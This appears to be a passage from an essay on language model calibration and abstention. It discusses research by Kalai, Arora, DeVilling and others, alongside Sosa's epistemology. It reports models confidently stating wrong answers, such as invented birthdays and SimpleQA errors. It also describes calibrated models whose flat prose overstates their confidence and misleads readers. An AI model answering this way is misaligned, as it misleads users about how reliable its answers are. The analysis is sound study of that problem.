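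Pretraining teaches a model to answer even when it doesn't know, a separate problem that calibration doesn't solve. Kalai and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3, an open model, to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A base model with no information about someone's birthday could be perfectly calibrated by spreading its probability evenly over 365 dates. If it then writes one of them, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The mistake is to give a date at all, which the model does because people who write about birthdays usually give one.

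Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, a calibrated base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, about 20% of similar questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen. OpenAI's summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

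Declining to answer complicates the finding that tuning erodes calibration. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) say that a well-tuned model should be poorly calibrated to its training text, in which people give dates far more often than they admit ignorance. A model that declines more often than people do in that text is less calibrated to it, but its confidence in the answers it does give could still match their accuracy.

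### Telling models what a mistake costs

The 2026 paper tests four leading models of late 2025 on the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning the score. Then they added a simple check: each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares below are calculated from the paper's scores.

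| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's right answers by 7 points and its wrong answers by 30. The model could therefore produce good evidence that many of its answers were unreliable, but ordinarily gave them anyway. All four models gave fewer right answers with the check, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank them lower for using it.

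The check relies on the model to assess itself, so it can't catch a mistake that the model repeats in its assessment. Sosa accepts a similar circularity in people, who have to use their own faculties to find out whether those faculties are reliable.

The researchers also told the models the scoring rule. With a penalty of 1 point for a mistake, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. The models also declined more often as the threshold rose, so the stakes affected their choices.

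But they didn't decline often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better to decline every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. SimpleQA may exaggerate this failure, because its makers picked questions that OpenAI's models found hard. A model could be well calibrated on obscure questions in general and still be overconfident on the ones that similar models had already got wrong.

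Following a stated threshold is also easier than choosing a sensible one. Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely specify how sure they want a model to be. A wrong guess about an acronym usually does little harm, but one about how much weight a lift can carry could be dangerous. Diana has to judge for herself how much risk is acceptable in the hunt, and this experiment didn't test whether models can do the same.

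### Training a model to fall back

In October 2026, Arora and colleagues reported a method for teaching a model to choose between answering and giving a safe fallback such as "I don't know". The reward is 1 for success, c for the fallback, and 0 for an error. This is the second version of the scoring rule above, with c as the threshold.

Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. In one test, a small network could either find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. When retreating earned a reward of 0.1, the network almost stopped retreating. When it earned 0.3 or more, the network soon retreated every time, because retreating earned more reward than trying while the network was still bad at mazes. Once it always retreated, it had no successes to learn from.

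Arora and colleagues therefore maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) ln P(success) + c ln(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of the success probability falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, so training no longer gets stuck at a policy of always falling back. However, the threshold becomes less exact. Suppose a model would solve a problem with probability s if it tried. If s is at least c, the formula is highest when the model always tries. If s is below c, the best policy is to try with probability (1 − c)/(1 − s). With c at 0.8 and a 50% chance of success, the model should try 40% of the time, whereas never trying would be best under the original reward.

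They trained two small Qwen3 base models on maths problems at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. The most cautious instruction was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing". On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% with ordinary training to 8.9% at this setting, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 points. The model must have been good at identifying which problems it would get wrong, because declining at random would have cut its successes by almost 90%, about as much as its errors.

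The cautious model still answered too often for the threshold it was given. The original error rate was 79.1%, so the original success rate was at most 20.9%, and the cautious model's was at most 17.8%. At most two thirds of its answers were therefore right, below the 80% threshold. Under the original reward, it would have averaged at most 0.76 per problem, compared with 0.80 for declining every problem. This may be partly because the formula allows some answers that are unlikely to be right, and partly because the AIME is harder than the training problems.

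The method did better than RLCR with a cutoff, in which a program withholds answers whose stated confidence is below a chosen level. At every level of caution, the fallback model succeeded more often for a given error rate. It also arguably resembles Diana more closely, because the model itself chooses whether to answer.

Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. Arora and colleagues tested the maths-trained model on AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions about history, medicine and other topics. They measured its F1 score, which is high only if the model declines most of the questions it should and few of the others. The score rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for a standard tuned model of the same size. This is encouraging but hard to interpret by itself, because a model that declines every question scores 0.67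 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

The last experiment used the game Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers squares on a grid and loses by hitting a mine. The fallback was to avoid mines until the turns ran out, even if the puzzle was unfinished. A model with no reward for this solved 67.4% of 500 new puzzles and hit a mine in 17.0%. Another copy, given a fallback reward of 0.5, solved 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Without the reward, mistakes became much more common late in the game, when a gamble was often the only remaining way to score. A model also has to adjust to the stage of the game, and in this experiment more caution led to more solved puzzles.

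These results don't show what leads a model to decline. It might recognize kinds of problems that it usually fails, or it might detect that its current solution has gone wrong. The written reasoning suggests that the second sometimes happens. In one example, the fallback model found a discrepancy in its derivation, wrote that it wasn't confident, and declined, whereas an ordinarily trained model facing similar trouble wrote that it would guess. But written reasoning doesn't always show what caused a choice. A stronger test would be to plant an error in a solution to an easy problem and see whether the model declines to answer or corrects the error.

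A model can also act on its confidence when that confidence isn't a good guide to whether its answers are right. In Kumaran's experiments, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. Sosa requires the assessment itself to be apt, so a hunter who faithfully follows a bad sense of her own range doesn't meet his standard.

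### Calibrated inside, certain in prose

A model can also answer when it should hedge. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it states every answer as fact, so a reader who believes them all will be wrong 15 times.

DeVilling blames preference tuning, because raters tend to prefer fluent, complete answers to ones that admit doubt. On this view, the result is what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. DeVilling's claim that nothing in the reward favors truth is too strong, because raters can recognize some mistakes and tuning greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA. But the example of the 50 answers is valid even if preference tuning isn't the cause.

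DeVilling concludes that calibration measures the wrong thing, but the problem may be that researchers have measured the model's internal confidence rather than the confidence its prose conveys. If readers take a flat statement to mean about 95% confidence, the prose in the example is overconfident by 25 points, even though the internal figure is accurate. Researchers could test hedges in the same way, by counting how often answers that begin with "I think" are right. This would also expose models that hedge too much. A model that adds "I may be wrong" to everything doesn't help readers decide which answers to check, much like the forecaster who says 60% every time.

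One way to tell whether the flat prose is a failure of competence or of honest communication is to ask the same model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. If it declines all 50 questions, it can act on its confidence, and the earlier prose was a failure to communicate. If it answers them all, it lacks part of the competence that knowing full well requires. The four models that Kalai and colleagues tested fell between these two results, since they declined more often as the penalty rose but not often enough.

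Whether a guess misleads anyone also depends on the setting. When the patient in the eye test says "E", nobody is misled, because the technician asked for a best guess. The same is true of a model taking an exam. But someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine hasn't asked for a guess, and will probably take a plain answer as a judgment. A model that treats every conversation as an exam will therefore mislead people, even if guessing was the right policy on the exam. We might call a person who did this dishonest, but that word usually implies an intention to mislead. DeVilling attributes no intentions to models, so the complaint is about how their statements affect readers.

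### Whether knowledge needs the second step

A model may be unable to satisfy Sosa's full account of judgment, even if it chooses well when to answer. According to the review of *Judgment and Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Sosa distinguishes endeavoring to do something from merely functioning, as a heart does when it pumps blood. The endeavor needn't be conscious. In Sosa's example, a driver absorbed in conversation still brakes intentionally at a red light. So a model wouldn't have to reflect consciously on its reliability, but it would have to be trying to answer aptly, and a high test score can't establish that.

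*A simpler model of judgment* argues that a judgment need only aim at being correct, and that none of Sosa's arguments shows that it must also aim at aptness. If this is right, models would face one less obstacle to making judgments, though they would still need to aim at the truth.

A more direct reply is that knowledge doesn't require the second step. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that on reliabilist views an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth, as long as it tracks the truth reliably. Sosa himself thinks that much everyday knowledge is animal knowledge and that stopping to examine it all would be impractical. He expects reflection in places such as courtrooms and laboratories, where people must weigh reasons for and against a claim. By this standard, a model that reliably names capital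 cities could know them without having any view about its own reliability.

This reply seems right about knowledge, but it gives calibration only a small role. The model would have animal knowledge of capital cities even if its stated confidence were wildly wrong, because only its answers would have to be apt. Unless credences can themselves be knowledge, as Moss holds, anyone defending calibration as an intellectual competence has to argue that it is valuable mainly at the second level, where it helps a model decide which questions to answer and how firmly.

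Carter argues that self-assessment can matter even for animal knowledge. In one version of Sosa's story, Diana has been drinking and it is foggy, so she thinks she will probably miss, though her skill is still good enough. Sosa also describes a basketball player who shoots from just inside his reliable range without knowing where that range ends. Both succeed through skill, but Diana has doubts that count against her success and the player has none. Carter thinks the patient in the eye test has doubts that matter in the same way as Diana's, and that his reliable guesses therefore aren't knowledge of any kind.

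If Carter is right, an underconfident model could be worse off than one with no view of its own reliability. Suppose two models name the same capital cities equally reliably, but the second also represents each of its answers as probably wrong. Both could have animal knowledge on Sosa's view, but on Carter's the second model's mistaken doubts would prevent it from knowing what the first knows. Better calibration would remove those doubts.
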